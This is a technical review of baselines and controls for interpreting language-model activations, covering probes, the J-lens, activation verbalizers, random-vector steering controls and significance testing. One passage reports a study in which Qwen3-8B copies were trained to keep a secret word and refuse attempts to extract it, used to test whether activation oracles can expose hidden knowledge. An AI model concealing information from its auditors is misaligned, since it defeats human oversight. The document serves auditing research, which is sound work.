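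Addition allows a stricter test, because the school method has intermediate values that anyone can check. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied versions of the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct from successive stages of its training. Number the columns from the right, and let a_i and b_i be the digits in column i and c_i the carry that enters it. The method computes

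r_i = a_i + b_i + c_i

The digit to write down is the remainder when r_i is divided by 10, and the carry c_(i+1) is 1 if r_i is at least 10 and 0 otherwise. Dalton trained linear probes to predict the carries from activations. The probes' accuracy was stable across layers and similar at an early and a late stage of training.

It would be easy to conclude that the model uses the school method, but a probe could get the carries from the digits. Column i produces a carry exactly when

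(a_i + b_i)·10^i + … + (a_1 + b_1)·10 + (a_0 + b_0) ≥ 10^(i+1)

The left-hand side is a weighted sum of digits that are all in the prompt, and a linear probe works by comparing a weighted sum with a threshold. Even a probe that used only the two digits in its own column could predict a carry whenever a_i + b_i is at least 10. It would be wrong only when the digits add up to 9 and a carry comes in, which happens in about 5 per cent of columns if the digits are random. An activation that holds the digits in a suitable form would therefore let a probe predict carries that the model never computed. Shuffling the labels would not expose this, because it breaks the link between the carries and the digits.

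Dalton treats a successful probe as evidence that the information is recoverable, not that the model uses it. Three attempts to change the carry inside the model did not reliably change the answer as the school method predicts. One attempt replaced activations with those from a problem with the opposite carry, and it gave the predicted answer in none of 64 cases. The intervention may have been in the wrong place, or the model may not represent carries as separate values.

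Dalton also applied the J-lens at 30 points where the model's written reasoning uses a carry. Finding the word "carry" at such a point would be weak evidence that the lens reads a step of the algorithm, because the reasoning is already about carrying and often contains the word, and because the word names the operation without giving its result. To show that it reads a step, the lens would have to rank the correct digit above the incorrect one and reverse that ranking on a matched problem with the opposite carry. Dalton concludes that the J-lens comparison can locate differences in processing between training stages but cannot determine whether the model is, for example, calculating a carry or checking one.

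A candidate list may also omit the right answer. Dalton notes earlier work in which small transformers learned modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face, using a method based on Fourier analysis. Dalton also notes work showing that different networks can learn different algorithms for the same task. A list of methods taught in school would not have included the Fourier method, and a forced choice from that list would still have returned a school method. Dalton knew of no earlier study establishing that a reasoning model uses a conventional algorithm.

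A convincing test of algorithm names would need independent evidence of which algorithm the model used on each problem, such as intermediate values that differ between algorithms. A researcher could then pair problems that have nearly the same wording but that the model solves with different algorithms, and include close alternatives, such as *mergesort* and *quicksort*, in the candidate list. To pass, the decoder would have to score the right name above the alternatives on both problems in a pair. A decoder that always favoured one name would fail, as would one that only detected that the problem involved sorting.

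## Comparisons with the prompt alone and with the decoder alone

A decoder can return the right concept because the prompt names or implies it, or because the decoder learned in its own training which answer usually fits. Shuffling the answers doesn't reveal any of these leaks, so a researcher needs a comparison that keeps the leak but removes the concept. In the table, "target model" means the model whose activations the researcher decodes.

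| How the answer leaks | Null hypothesis | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt names it | Any word in the prompt would score as well | The same word without the task, or a rival word that the prompt also names |
| The prompt implies it | A reader of the prompt would do as well | A text-only baseline |
| The decoder knows it | The decoder would answer the same way whatever the target model knew | A target model that lacks the knowledge or has learned something different |

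### When the prompt names the answer

The copying experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also measured how much the mere presence of a word contributes to a J-lens readout. Each prompt told the model to concentrate on the target concept, described the concept as irrelevant to the task, told the model not to think about it, or only mentioned it. Each of these four types had five to eight phrasings.

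The target almost never ranked first when it wasn't mentioned in the prompt. In two of the three tasks, it ranked first nearly as often after a bare mention as after an instruction to concentrate on it. Telling the model not to think about the target had about the same effect as mentioning it. On every model, calling the target irrelevant made it rank first much less often than mentioning it did.

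The baseline prompts lacked both the target word and the instruction to concentrate on it, so comparing against their near-zero result overstates the instruction's effect. Most of the increase came from including the word. The fair estimate of the instruction's effect is the small gap between prompts that said to concentrate on the word and prompts that only mentioned it. The word's presence doesn't fully explain the readout, since prompts that called the target irrelevant also contained it but gave different results. How the model treats a word matters, but a high rank for a word in the prompt is weak evidence that the model is deliberately working with it.

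The third task, silently counting the characters in a line, gave a different pattern. On Claude Opus 4.5, the top-ranked numbers matched the true count between 14 and 56 per cent of the time, depending only on how the researchers phrased the instruction to concentrate. A study that used one phrasing could have obtained any result in that range.

A prompt can also raise the score of a concept that is false of the text. Gurnee and colleagues showed a model some JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was Python. The score for "python" rose sharply. To test whether the model was now processing the code as Python, they built a probe from the difference between activations on real Python and on real JavaScript, and removed the part that J-lens directions could account for. The instruction barely moved this probe, but real Python moved it a lot. They found the same with verb tense, parts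 of speech and capital letters, using 24 texts for each. Across the four properties, the instruction typically raised the J-lens score by several standard deviations but left the probe within about one standard deviation of its baseline. Real examples moved the probe by three to six standard deviations. So "python" in the readout indicated that the prompt had mentioned Python, but was little evidence of how the model processed the code.

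### When the prompt names every candidate

One way to control for naming is to name every candidate in the prompt. In another experiment from the same paper, the prompt listed a series of past choices between A and B, ending in A, and told the model that the last outcome had made it either happy or sad. The model had to consider whether to repeat or switch its choice and then answer with one letter. Although the prompt named both strategies, the J-lens readout at the end of the prompt contained mainly "repeat" and "continuation" after a happy outcome, and mainly "switch" and "change" after a sad one.

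A small calculation shows why candidates that leak equally make a strong control. Let the score of a word be

score = background + effect of naming + effect of the model's choice

Suppose the background is 1 for *repeat* and 2 for *switch*, naming adds 4 to each, and the model's choice adds 2 to the word for the chosen strategy. Then *repeat* scores higher after a happy outcome (7 to 6), and *switch* scores higher after a sad one (8 to 5). If the readout reflected only naming and background, *switch* would score higher on both prompts, 6 to 5. A candidate that the prompt doesn't name, such as *explore*, would be a poor distractor because, with a background of 2, it would score below both named words even if the model had chosen nothing.

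The argument assumes that being named in the prompt helps both words equally, so the prompt should mention them equally often and in similar positions. Two named concepts don't usually displace each other. When Gurnee and colleagues told a model to concentrate on two unrelated concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, one concept was in the top ten at 46 per cent of the tokens where the other was, compared with 53 per cent when they measured the second concept on a separate prompt. The presence of "repeat" is therefore unlikely to explain why "switch" is nearly absent after a happy outcome.

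Even if a prompt names the candidates equally, it may still imply one of them. "Happy" may be associated with carrying on and "sad" with changing course, so the readout could reflect the tone of the prompt. A researcher could check this by reversing the rule, so that a happy outcome means the model should switch. The published result also comes from one pair of prompts, so it is an illustration rather than a success rate.

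### When the prompt implies the answer

Patterns of word co-occurrence alone can link a text to a place, a date or a feeling. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) measured how much information these patterns carry, using static word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector computed from the words that tend to occur near it. "Sharp" therefore has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". To represent a name or a story, Barenholtz averaged the vectors of its words, which discards their order. No language model processes the text.

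Barenholtz first tested a well-known result from 2024. Gurnee and Tegmark had used linear probes to predict the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures from a model's activations on their names, and took the results as evidence for the beginnings of a world model. Barenholtz trained the same type of probe on their data, but with word vectors in place of activations. The table gives R², the share of the variation that a probe explains, for 5,984 places and 4,707 people that the probes had not seen in training. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

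| Input to the probe | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of GloVe word vectors | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Average of Wikipedia word vectors | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia vector for the place or person | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B activations | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
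| Llama-2-7B activations | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Simple word averages explain about half the variation or more. This can come from mundane associations. For example, the names of eastern places have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the names of western places are closer to American universities such as Purdue. These words help to sort places by country, which is most of the task, without specifying a longitude. A predictor given only each place's country reaches an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude.

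The third row uses one vector for each Wikipedia article. By R², these vectors match Pythia on coordinates and Llama-2 on year of death. The comparison favours the baseline, because each vector is already linked to the right place or person, whereas a language model has to infer which one a name refers to. Pythia's median error on places is half that of the article vectors, so its activations evidently support more precise locations for most places. The two R² values are still nearly equal because R² squares the errors, and a minority of places put on the wrong continent can cancel out greater precision on the rest.

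A real map should extend to regions the probe wasn't trained on. Barenholtz trained probes on four continents and tested them on the fifth, holding out each continent in turn. Every representation did worse than predicting the average of the held-out coordinates. When whole periods of history were held out, the static vectors again scored below zero, but Pythia scored 0.11 and Llama-2 scored 0.19. Associations with individual words don't obviously explain this small advantage.

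A text can imply the answer without naming it. Sofroniew and colleagues, who studied emotion concepts in Claude, asked for stories in which a character feels an emotion but neither the word for it nor its direct synonyms appear. Barenholtz used 709 stories, covering 12 emotions, that an independent replication had generated from the same prompt. Averaged word vectors identified the right emotion in 41 to 51 per cent of stories on new topics. Always choosing the most frequent emotion would have been right for 11 per cent. Even directions built only from the vectors of the 12 emotion words, without any stories, were right for 28 to 33 per cent.

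The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. In a set of sentences describing pain and matched controls, keyword counts separated the two with an AUROC of 0.73, static word vectors with 0.85 to 0.88, and the activations of 25 language models with 0.91 to 1.00. The models' lead over word vectors is roughly half their lead over keyword counts. The lead over word vectors widens in a harder comparison, where word vectors only weakly separated pain from intense positive experiences (0.66 to 0.71), while the activations of every model separated the two.

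In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) applied a shuffled control and a text control to the same probes. Their models read short stories about harm and judged how responsible or blameworthy each person was. In one story, a general allows a strike on a building without knowing that workers are inside, but the platoon leader and the soldier who carry it out do know. The probes used the models' activations to predict whether each person acted intentionally, acted freely, could foresee the harm, could have prevented it, and had a duty to prevent it.

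In all five models, the probes beat identical probes trained on shuffled labels, which stayed near chance. The text control was a classifier that used the words of the story, giving more weight to words that few stories contain. The probes beat this classifier across most layers in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, but not consistently in the two smallest models, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. The shuffled-label control alone would not have revealed this difference between the models.

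Even the favourable results don't show how much the activations add, because word counts are a weak baseline. The counts for the story about the strike are the same whether the question concerns the general, who did not know about the workers, or the soldier, who did. The probes also had the advantage of using the activation from which the model predicts its verdict, after it has written out its reasoning, which may state outright that the general did not know. Yu and colleagues therefore also probed the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Average accuracy there was 73.8 per cent, compared with 71.1 per cent at the verdict, so written reasoning can't be the only source of the probes' success. A more demanding test would compare probes on these earlier activations with a language model given the story and the question.

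### When the decoder already knows the answer

Unlike a linear lens, a decoder that is a language model can draw on facts of its own. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested two such decoders. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a prompt for an ordinary language model, which continues the text with no extra training. Latent Interpretation Tuning, or LIT, fine-tunes the decoder to answer questions about activations, much as an activation oracle does. As a text-only baseline, the researchers gave the same language model the original text and the question.

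The questions were about facts such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport or a star's constellation. They came from a benchmark that earlier work had used to show that such decoders succeed. The table gives average accuracy over six kinds of question.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text only | 64% | 68% |

Results varied by question. On Llama, LIT scored 84 per cent on athletes' sports, against 76 for the baseline, but only 45 per cent on the countries that dishes come from, against 58. Patchscopes came last, although the scoring favoured it. It produced one output for each layer of the decoder, and an answer counted as correct if any of these outputs contained the right word.

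Li and colleagues then tested whether text inversion could account for LIT's results. They trained a model on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct a prompt from its activations, then gave the reconstructions to an ordinary copy of Llama along with the questions. The copy averaged 64 per cent, the same as LIT. The activations therefore preserve enough of the prompt for a decoder to recover the question's subject and supply the fact from memory. This shows that the benchmark can't distinguish recovering the prompt from reading the target model's knowledge, though it doesn't prove that LIT works by recovering the prompt.

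We can tell whether an answer came from the target or the decoder only if the two models were trained on different information. Li and colleagues invented people with a home country, a favourite food and four other attributes. They fine-tuned the target on biographies of these people and did not give the biographies to the decoder. In one version, the attributes fitted the cultural associations of the names. A second version shuffled the attributes among the people, and a third made up both the names and the attributes. The table shows home-country accuracy for the Llama models.

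| Method | Attributes fit the names | Attributes shuffled | Names and attributes invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIT | 72% | 3% | 0% |
| Patchscopes | 17% | 9% | 0% |
| Text only | 36% | 2% | 0% |

LIT lost almost all of its accuracy when a name no longer gave away the country. Its score in the first column, double the baseline, is therefore weak evidence that it reads much from the activations. On the shuffled version, the decoder's answers also matched the original attributes, which fitted the familiar associations of the names, better than the attributes the target had learned.

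Another possible reason for the failure is that the experiments used activations from the first 15 layers, where the target may not yet have retrieved the person's attributes. In a related test with a larger set of invented people, a linear probe trained directly on the target's activations scored only 18 to 38 per cent, depending on the attribute. If the activations lack this information, the decoder should give no answer, but these decoders gave plausible ones.

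Li and colleagues also tested the reverse case, training the decoder on facts about invented people that the target had not been trained on. A faithful decoder should have scored zero, but LIT averaged 27 per cent over the six attributes and Patchscopes 37 per cent. The averages were about the same, at 24 and 35 per cent, when the target had been trained on invented people too. Guessing contributed to all these figures, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but a decoder that guesses is not reading the activation, and neither is one that recalls facts from its own training.

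For future tests, Li and colleagues suggest questions that the target and the decoder answer differently when given the same text. If the decoder switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's activations, the answer probably came from those activations. Naming both strategies in the prompt works the same way, because in both cases the leak favours a different answer from the one the claim predicts.

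### Separating the reading from the answering

When a decoder answers in a single step, a researcher can't tell whether a wrong answer came from misreading the activation or from filling a gap from memory. For example, given an activation from a sentence about an awards ceremony in 2002, the decoder might correctly report a ceremony but invent the host. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) splits the task between two models. The first reconstructs the source text from the activation at the text's last token, without seeing any question. The second answers questions using only the reconstruction. A researcher can inspect the reconstruction to find which step introduced an error.

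The reconstructing model was trained first to reproduce texts, and then to prefer reconstructions that keep the gist, the details, and the names and numbers. On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, the new method, with a smaller model doing the reconstruction, scored 0.625 on questions about the gist and 0.623 on questions about details, on a scale from 0 to 1. The same model scored 0.346 and 0.433 before the preference training, and the best earlier decoder scored 0.454 and 0.531.

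Some of this gain may come from the way outputs were scored. One model, Qwen3-32B, answered the questions and graded the answers both during training and in the final test, so the reconstructing model may have learned to produce text that this grader scores highly. The share of its outputs in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats also rose from 1.5 to 36.6 per cent. Still, in a separate test on clinical summaries with a different grader, the method produced invented patient names far less often than decoders trained to answer questions directly.

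The method reduces invented content, but it trains the decoder to reconstruct the prompt. A perfect reconstruction would be a copy of the prompt, so a model answering from it would score the same as a text-only baseline. Zhao and colleagues can therefore show that a decoder describes the target model's input more accurately, but not whether the target inferred anything from that input.

### A hidden word that the prompt doesn't contain

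Researchers can avoid many of these leaks by putting the answer in the target's weights. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) did this with a version of the guessing game that Karvonen and colleagues used to test activation oracles. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five words secret: "book", "flag", "leaf", "moon" or "wave". Cooperative copies gave clues without saying the word, and strict copies learned to refuse attempts to extract it. An ordinary oracle, trained only on activations from the original model, then had to name the word from activations on each copy's response. The table shows how often it gave the exact word, averaged over ten cooperative and ten strict copies.

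| What the target was asked to do | Cooperative | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Give a hint | 93% | 36% |
| Reveal the word | 58% | 0.4% |
| Think about the word without revealing it | 66% | 20% |
| Write controlled or uninformative text | 71% | 2% |
| Answer an unrelated request | 0% | 0% |

The 93 per cent is the most impressive figure but the hardest to interpret, because a good hint lets a reader guess the word. If a target writes that the thing lights up the night sky, an oracle could recover that sentence from the activations and guess "moon" from it, as any reader could. Measuring what the activations added would require the success rate of a reader who has only the hints. The 71 per cent on uninformative text is lower but is better evidence that the activations added something, since that text gives a reader few clues.

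The unrelated requests test whether training leaves a trace of the secret word even when the model has no use for it. The oracle never named the word in this condition. In the oracle's full ranking, the word's median rank was fairly high, between 120 and 2,513 in a vocabulary of about 152,000, but this is poor evidence of a trace. Each word's rank changed little with the type of training. "Moon" stayed between 120 and 238, and "leaf" between 1,643 and 2,513. Background scores in the oracle would produce the same pattern. A direct check would be to look up the rank of "moon" on copies that are hiding "leaf".

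Bersia and Gaintseva also looked for a trace with two other methods. In one, they subtracted the original model's average activation from the average for each fine-tuned copy and applied the logit lens to the difference. For cooperative copies trained only on the game, four of the five words ranked between 352 and 3,770 on unrelated requests, and the fifth, "book", ranked about 47,000th. The median for shuffled labels was about 75,000. In the other copies, the words mostly ranked in the tens of thousands. Some copies therefore seem to carry a lasting trace that does not show up in the oracle's answers. The other method, linear probes, identified the word almost perfectly in all conditions, but the training and test examples came from the same copies, so the probes may have learned to recognise each copy by other effects of its training.

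### Recoverable from the text and still in use

A concept that any reader could infer from the prompt may also be one that the model represents and uses. For example, given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a text-only baseline would return "spider" every time, so a decoder that returns "spider" gives an auditor no new information about the prompt. The decoder's output may still correctly describe how the model arrives at 8. The J-lens does show "spider" in the middle layers on this prompt, and the baseline's success is no reason to doubt that result.

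Barenholtz accepts this point and does not conclude that language models lack models of the world. Barenholtz also found the word associations inside the activations. After everything that a linear map could predict from the static vectors was removed from the activations, the R² for coordinates in Llama-2 fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Adding the static vectors to the full activations raised R² by at most 0.01. The model may build something more elaborate from these associations. The results count specifically against inferring from successful decoding that the model contains a map.

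A text-only baseline does limit how much a decoder can add for someone who already has the text:

added value = accuracy with text and readout − accuracy with text alone

The possible gain over the baseline from choosing between the two methods' answers can be larger than the gap between their scores. In the earlier example of 100 programming problems, the decoder got 70 right and the baseline 68, but the decoder was right on 8 problems that the baseline got wrong. Someone who always knew which method to trust would get 76, so choosing between their answers can add at most 8 points to the baseline's score. A baseline that reads the text better might reduce that gain. The same limit applies when the answer concerns the model itself, such as a hidden behaviour that a simple word count of its transcripts might reveal.

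The limit concerns what an auditor learns, and a model can depend heavily on a representation from which an auditor learns nothing. In the study by Yu and colleagues, probes on the two smallest models did not consistently outperform word counts. But when the researchers shifted those models' activations along the probes' directions for intention and duty, the models' verdicts on responsibility and blame changed as psychological theory predicts, as they did in the three larger models.

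## Intervention experiments: random directions and randomised networks

A decoder can read a concept from an activation even if the model never uses the concept. To test whether it does, researchers change the activation along the concept's direction and observe how the output changes. They can add the direction (steering), remove the activation's component along it (ablation), or exchange one concept's component for another's (a swap).

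Almost any large change to an activation will alter the output, so researchers repeat the intervention with a random vector of the same length. How strict this control is depends on how they draw the vector.

### The geometry of a random direction

The cosine of the angle between two unit vectors is their inner product. Fix one vector and draw the other uniformly from all directions in d dimensions. We can choose coordinates so that the fixed vector is the first axis, which makes the cosine equal to the random vector's first coordinate. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

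1/√d

For d = 4,096, the length of an activation in Llama-3.1-8B, this is 1/64, or about 0.016. A random direction contains almost nothing of the concept under study, as a control should, but it is a weak baseline because it also contains almost nothing of anything else the model represents.

Activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose 40 of the 4,096 dimensions hold 90 per cent of the variance. A uniformly random vector has on average about 1 per cent of its squared length in those 40 dimensions, while a concept vector computed from real activations might have 90 per cent there. If later layers respond mainly to those dimensions, the random vector would need to be almost ten times as long to have a comparable effect.

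Measurements in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggest that the handicap is real. The researchers fed unit vectors into the next layer's MLP block and measured the size of its output. In the middle layers, the output for J-lens vectors rose to about ten times that for uniformly random vectors.

The problem is worse for ablation. Removing an activation's component along a random direction takes away on average 1/4,096 of its squared length, so the output will hardly change. A fairer control changes the activation by the same amount as the ablation being tested. Gurnee and colleagues used such controls when they removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position while a model described its stream of consciousness. The model's use of experiential language fell sharply after the ablation but stayed close to normal after other changes of the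 same size.

### Stricter comparison vectors

The table lists comparison vectors roughly from the easiest to beat to the hardest.

| Comparison vector | How to get it | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | Draw from all directions equally | Any change of this size would do |
| Rotated set | Apply one random rotation to all the concept vectors | Any set with these lengths and angles would do |
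| Covariance-matched | Draw from a Gaussian with the covariance of real activations | Any change typical of this layer would do |
| Leading principal component | Take the direction in which activations vary most | Any heavily used direction would do |
| Another concept of the same category | Build it with the same method and use it at the same strength | Any concept of this kind would do |

For a single vector, rotation is no stricter than a uniform draw, because the rotated vector is equally likely to point anywhere. Rotation is useful when the claim is about a whole set of vectors. Gurnee and colleagues searched for attention heads that pass J-lens vectors from one position to another strongly and without scrambling them, then repeated the search with a rotated copy of the vectors. The best heads for the real set clearly outperformed the best heads for the rotated set on both criteria,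 so the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them can't explain the result.

To draw a covariance-matched vector, a researcher takes a vector z of independent standard normal numbers, multiplies it by Σ^(1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and rescales the result to the concept vector's length. In the example with 40 dominant dimensions, the cosine between two such vectors typically has an absolute value of about 0.14, compared with 0.016 for uniform draws. A covariance-matched vector will therefore contain a little of many real concepts, sometimes including the one under study. If the concept vector has a smaller advantage over this control than over uniform draws, part of the reason may be that the control contains some of the concept.

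Principal components can be strong opponents too. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, showed that the J-lens matrix J favours directions with three properties. For a unit vector v,

‖Jv‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

where a(v) is the average size of the effect that a small nudge along v has on the final layer. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1 and measure how consistent that effect is across later token positions (ρ_τ) and across contexts (ρ_c). They measured all three on unseen text for the leading directions of J in four open models. These directions had more consistent effects than random ones in every model. But principal components also had large effects, and in Qwen3-14B they matched the J-lens directions on size after the first five. A study that measured only how much an intervention changed the output might not be able to tell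 the two apart.

Ostrow and colleagues also proved that a direction the J-lens favours can account for any share of the activations' variance. Matching a control on variance therefore doesn't guarantee that it has a similar effect on later layers. Researchers could instead match on the effect directly by choosing comparison vectors with similar ‖Jv‖.

### Swapping one concept for another

The J-lens swap uses the strictest kind of comparison, another concept of the same category. Let V be a matrix whose two columns are the J-lens directions for a source word and a target word. The researchers compute the activation's coordinates along these directions, c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. They then exchange the two coordinates to get c′ and set

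h′ = h + V(c′ − c)

The part of the activation perpendicular to both directions stays the same.

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues prompted a model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They swapped the item for another from the same category that was not among the model's ten most likely answers. For comparison, they built concept vectors without the lens, from activations on the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept. They split each vector into a combination of 16 J-lens vectors and a remainder, and rescaled all changes to the same size.

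| Vectors used for the swap | Share of the concept vector's variance | Target reached the top five answers |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | Not applicable | 88% |
| Lens component of the concept vector | 6–7% | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | About 93% | 5% |

The remainder is a much better control than a random vector because it comes from real activations about the same concept. The remainder's 5 per cent result is good evidence that not just any concept-related change of this size would work. But the J-lens finds directions by their average effect on producing a word, so we should expect those directions to be effective at making a model produce that word.

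Two-step questions avoid this circularity, because the swapped concept isn't the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" in the question about how many legs the web-spinning animal has, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, with targets drawn at random from the same category, the target's answer came first in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

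A random vector might stop a model from saying "8", but it would rarely make the model say "6". Requiring a specific new answer therefore guards against mistaking disruption for a successful swap. However, a disrupted model may fall back on a common answer, such as 4 legs, that happens to be correct for the target. Scoring each swap against the target of a different swap, as in a shuffled control, would show how often this happens.

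The direction for "spider" might also contain some of the direction for "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To check, the researchers compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer at different depths. The intermediate swaps took effect about 17 per cent earlier, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it works out the answer.

They then split vectors for the intermediate concepts in the same way, using 90 prompts. Swaps succeeded in 61 per cent of trials with the lens component, 60 per cent with raw J-lens vectors and 28 per cent with the remainder. The remainder's effect is substantial, and a comparison with random vectors alone would not have revealed it. Its success rate fell to 6 per cent when the researchers held the concept's lens coordinates at their original values, so that later layers could not write the new concept into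 them. They conclude that the remainder works mostly through the lens directions. However, holding those coordinates fixed also keeps the original concept in place, which could by itself pull the model back towards its first answer.

In 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and number words, the target's answer came first 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. Success also varied by topic, with countries working best and number words poorly. The model may compute with small numbers in some other way, or it may represent them in directions that the lens doesn't capture, so a failed swap is weak evidence that a concept is unused.

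Researchers can also keep the vector and change the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model passages in one language and swapped that language's name for another. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. General damage to the model would probably have affected the continuation too.

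In the earlier example where a model had to repeat or switch its choice between A and B, swapping the two strategies changed A to B on one prompt and B to A on the other. A disturbance can easily flip a choice between two letters by accident, but one that only favoured B could not have produced both changes.

### What three random seeds can establish

Many steering studies use random vectors, often only a few, as their main control. Deng (2026), in *GEMS*, developed a way to steer a model with three concepts at once and tested it on Qwen3.5-4B-Base in two scenarios. One was the trolley problem, and the other was a memo about a cancelled project, with vectors for empathy, accountability and minimalism. For each vector, Deng found the 50 tokens whose logits rose most when that vector was added alone. Deng then added all three vectors at once and counted how often the probability of each group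 of tokens rose across 50 variants of the prompt.

The control repeated the procedure with random vectors from three seeds, giving 18 results.

| Vectors | Average over six token groups | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 77% | 58% and 88% |
| Random, first seed | 44% | 18% and 70% |
| Random, second seed | 50% | 38% and 76% |
| Random, third seed | 51% | 10% and 76% |

The concept vectors have a clear advantage on average, but not on every group. The third random seed beat the concept vector for empathy (64 against 58 per cent) and for minimalism (76 against 70 per cent). On another group it scored 10 per cent, which means that its random vectors lowered the group's probability on 45 of 50 prompts. That effect is more consistent than the best concept vector's, which raised its group's probability on 44.

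Deng tested each rate against 50 per cent, treating the prompts as independent. Of the 18 random results, four are significant according to the text, five according to the table, and six under the stated test, a two-sided binomial test. Chance alone should produce about one. The excess suggests that the test is wrong for these data. The same vectors act on 50 versions of one scenario, so they tend to push a group of tokens the same way on most of them. This template problem also undermines the p-values for the concept vectors, which are as low as 1.6 × 10⁻⁸.

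The sampling unit should be the seed. None of the three seeds reached the concept vectors' average, so the permutation p-value is (1 + 0)/(3 + 1), or 0.25. If a share q of all seeds would reach that average, three seeds would all miss it with probability (1 − q)³, which stays above 5 per cent until q is about 0.63. Three failures therefore can't rule out that more than half of all seeds would reach the average.

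Assuming that seed averages are normally distributed makes the evidence look much stronger, with a p-value of about 0.01, but that figure relies on a standard deviation estimated from three numbers. Without assuming normality, a permutation test could give a p-value as low as 0.05 with 19 seeds and 0.01 with 99.

More seeds would not correct the bias in how the tokens were chosen. Deng chose each group because a concept vector raised those tokens. If the random vectors were scored on the same groups, as the labels in the results suggest, there was no particular reason to expect them to raise those tokens. A fairer control would give each random vector its own group of 50 tokens, chosen in the same way. If the concept vectors still did better, this would be evidence that their effects survive combination better than those of random vectors. Checking whether those effects have anything to do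 with empathy would still require looking at the tokens.

### When the control changes the conclusion

Random vectors are most informative when they work as well as the real one. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied unfinished sentences that name two people, one of them twice. In one example, Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands a drink to someone, so the correct continuation is "Mary". Early in training, Pythia models prefer the repeated name. After 2,000 training steps, Pythia 160M's logit for the correct name was on average 0.753 lower than its logit for the repeated one.

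The researchers replaced the activations at the second "John" with those from a matched prompt that had a different name there. This raised the difference by 0.953, but random vectors of the same length raised it by 0.920. At the end of training, the matched replacement lowered the difference by 4.123 and the random one by 4.126. The effect therefore came from removing the original activations, whatever replaced them. A random vector is a much harder baseline to beat here than in steering, because a replacement erases the original activation completely.

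They also fitted a direction that separates repeated names from unrepeated ones. If this direction caused the early preference for "John", removing it should improve accuracy, but accuracy fell from 31.7 per cent to 29.0 per cent, and to 23.0 per cent when they subtracted four times as much. Removing random directions, a direction perpendicular to the fitted one or a direction fitted to shuffled labels made little difference. The fitted direction therefore had a specific effect, but it was the opposite of the predicted one. Reporting only that this effect was larger than that of the random directions would have hidden the failed prediction.

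The control can be a set of attention heads instead of a vector. Dahiya and Blondin identified heads that copy the repeated name, replaced their outputs with averages from other prompts, and measured how much this favoured the correct name. They compared the result with those from replacing 200 sets of other heads from the same layers, matched on six properties such as attention to each name and output size. The stricter measure in the table also requires the correct name to score higher than an unrelated third name.

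| Model and measure | Selected heads | Range of the 200 matched sets | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released Pythia 160M, two names | +1.092 | −0.023 to +0.056 | 0.005 |
| Released Pythia 160M, three names | +0.410 | −0.023 to +0.054 | 0.005 |
| Retrained 160M model, two names | +0.319 | −0.007 to +0.316 | 0.005 |
| Retrained 160M model, three names | +0.240 | −0.016 to +0.250 | 0.015 |

With 200 comparison sets, p can't go below 1/201, or about 0.005. The first and third rows both reach this limit, although the selected heads had almost 20 times the effect of the strongest matched set in one case and only slightly more effect in the other. Because the p-value doesn't show this difference, a paper that reports one from matched controls should also give the range of the controls' effects.

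Gurnee and colleagues used an easier comparison when they switched off the attention heads that best pass on J-lens vectors. The model then reported an injected concept 9 per cent of the time, down from 54 per cent, while switching off random heads from the same layers did not reduce the rate. But they had chosen the first group partly for how strongly those heads amplify J-lens vectors, and they matched the random heads only on layer and number. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether switching off other strong heads would also have lowered the rate.

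### Reporting where a concept was injected

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines several controls in one task. The prompt lists ten words with labels. The researchers add a concept vector at one of the words, or make no change, and the model must give the label of the affected word or answer "none". They compared concept vectors with uniformly random vectors of the same length. The table gives results for the labels 0 to 9 in order.

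| Model | Concept vector: correct position | Random vector: correct position | Random vector: any position | No injection: any position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 0.8% | 3.4% | 3.3% |
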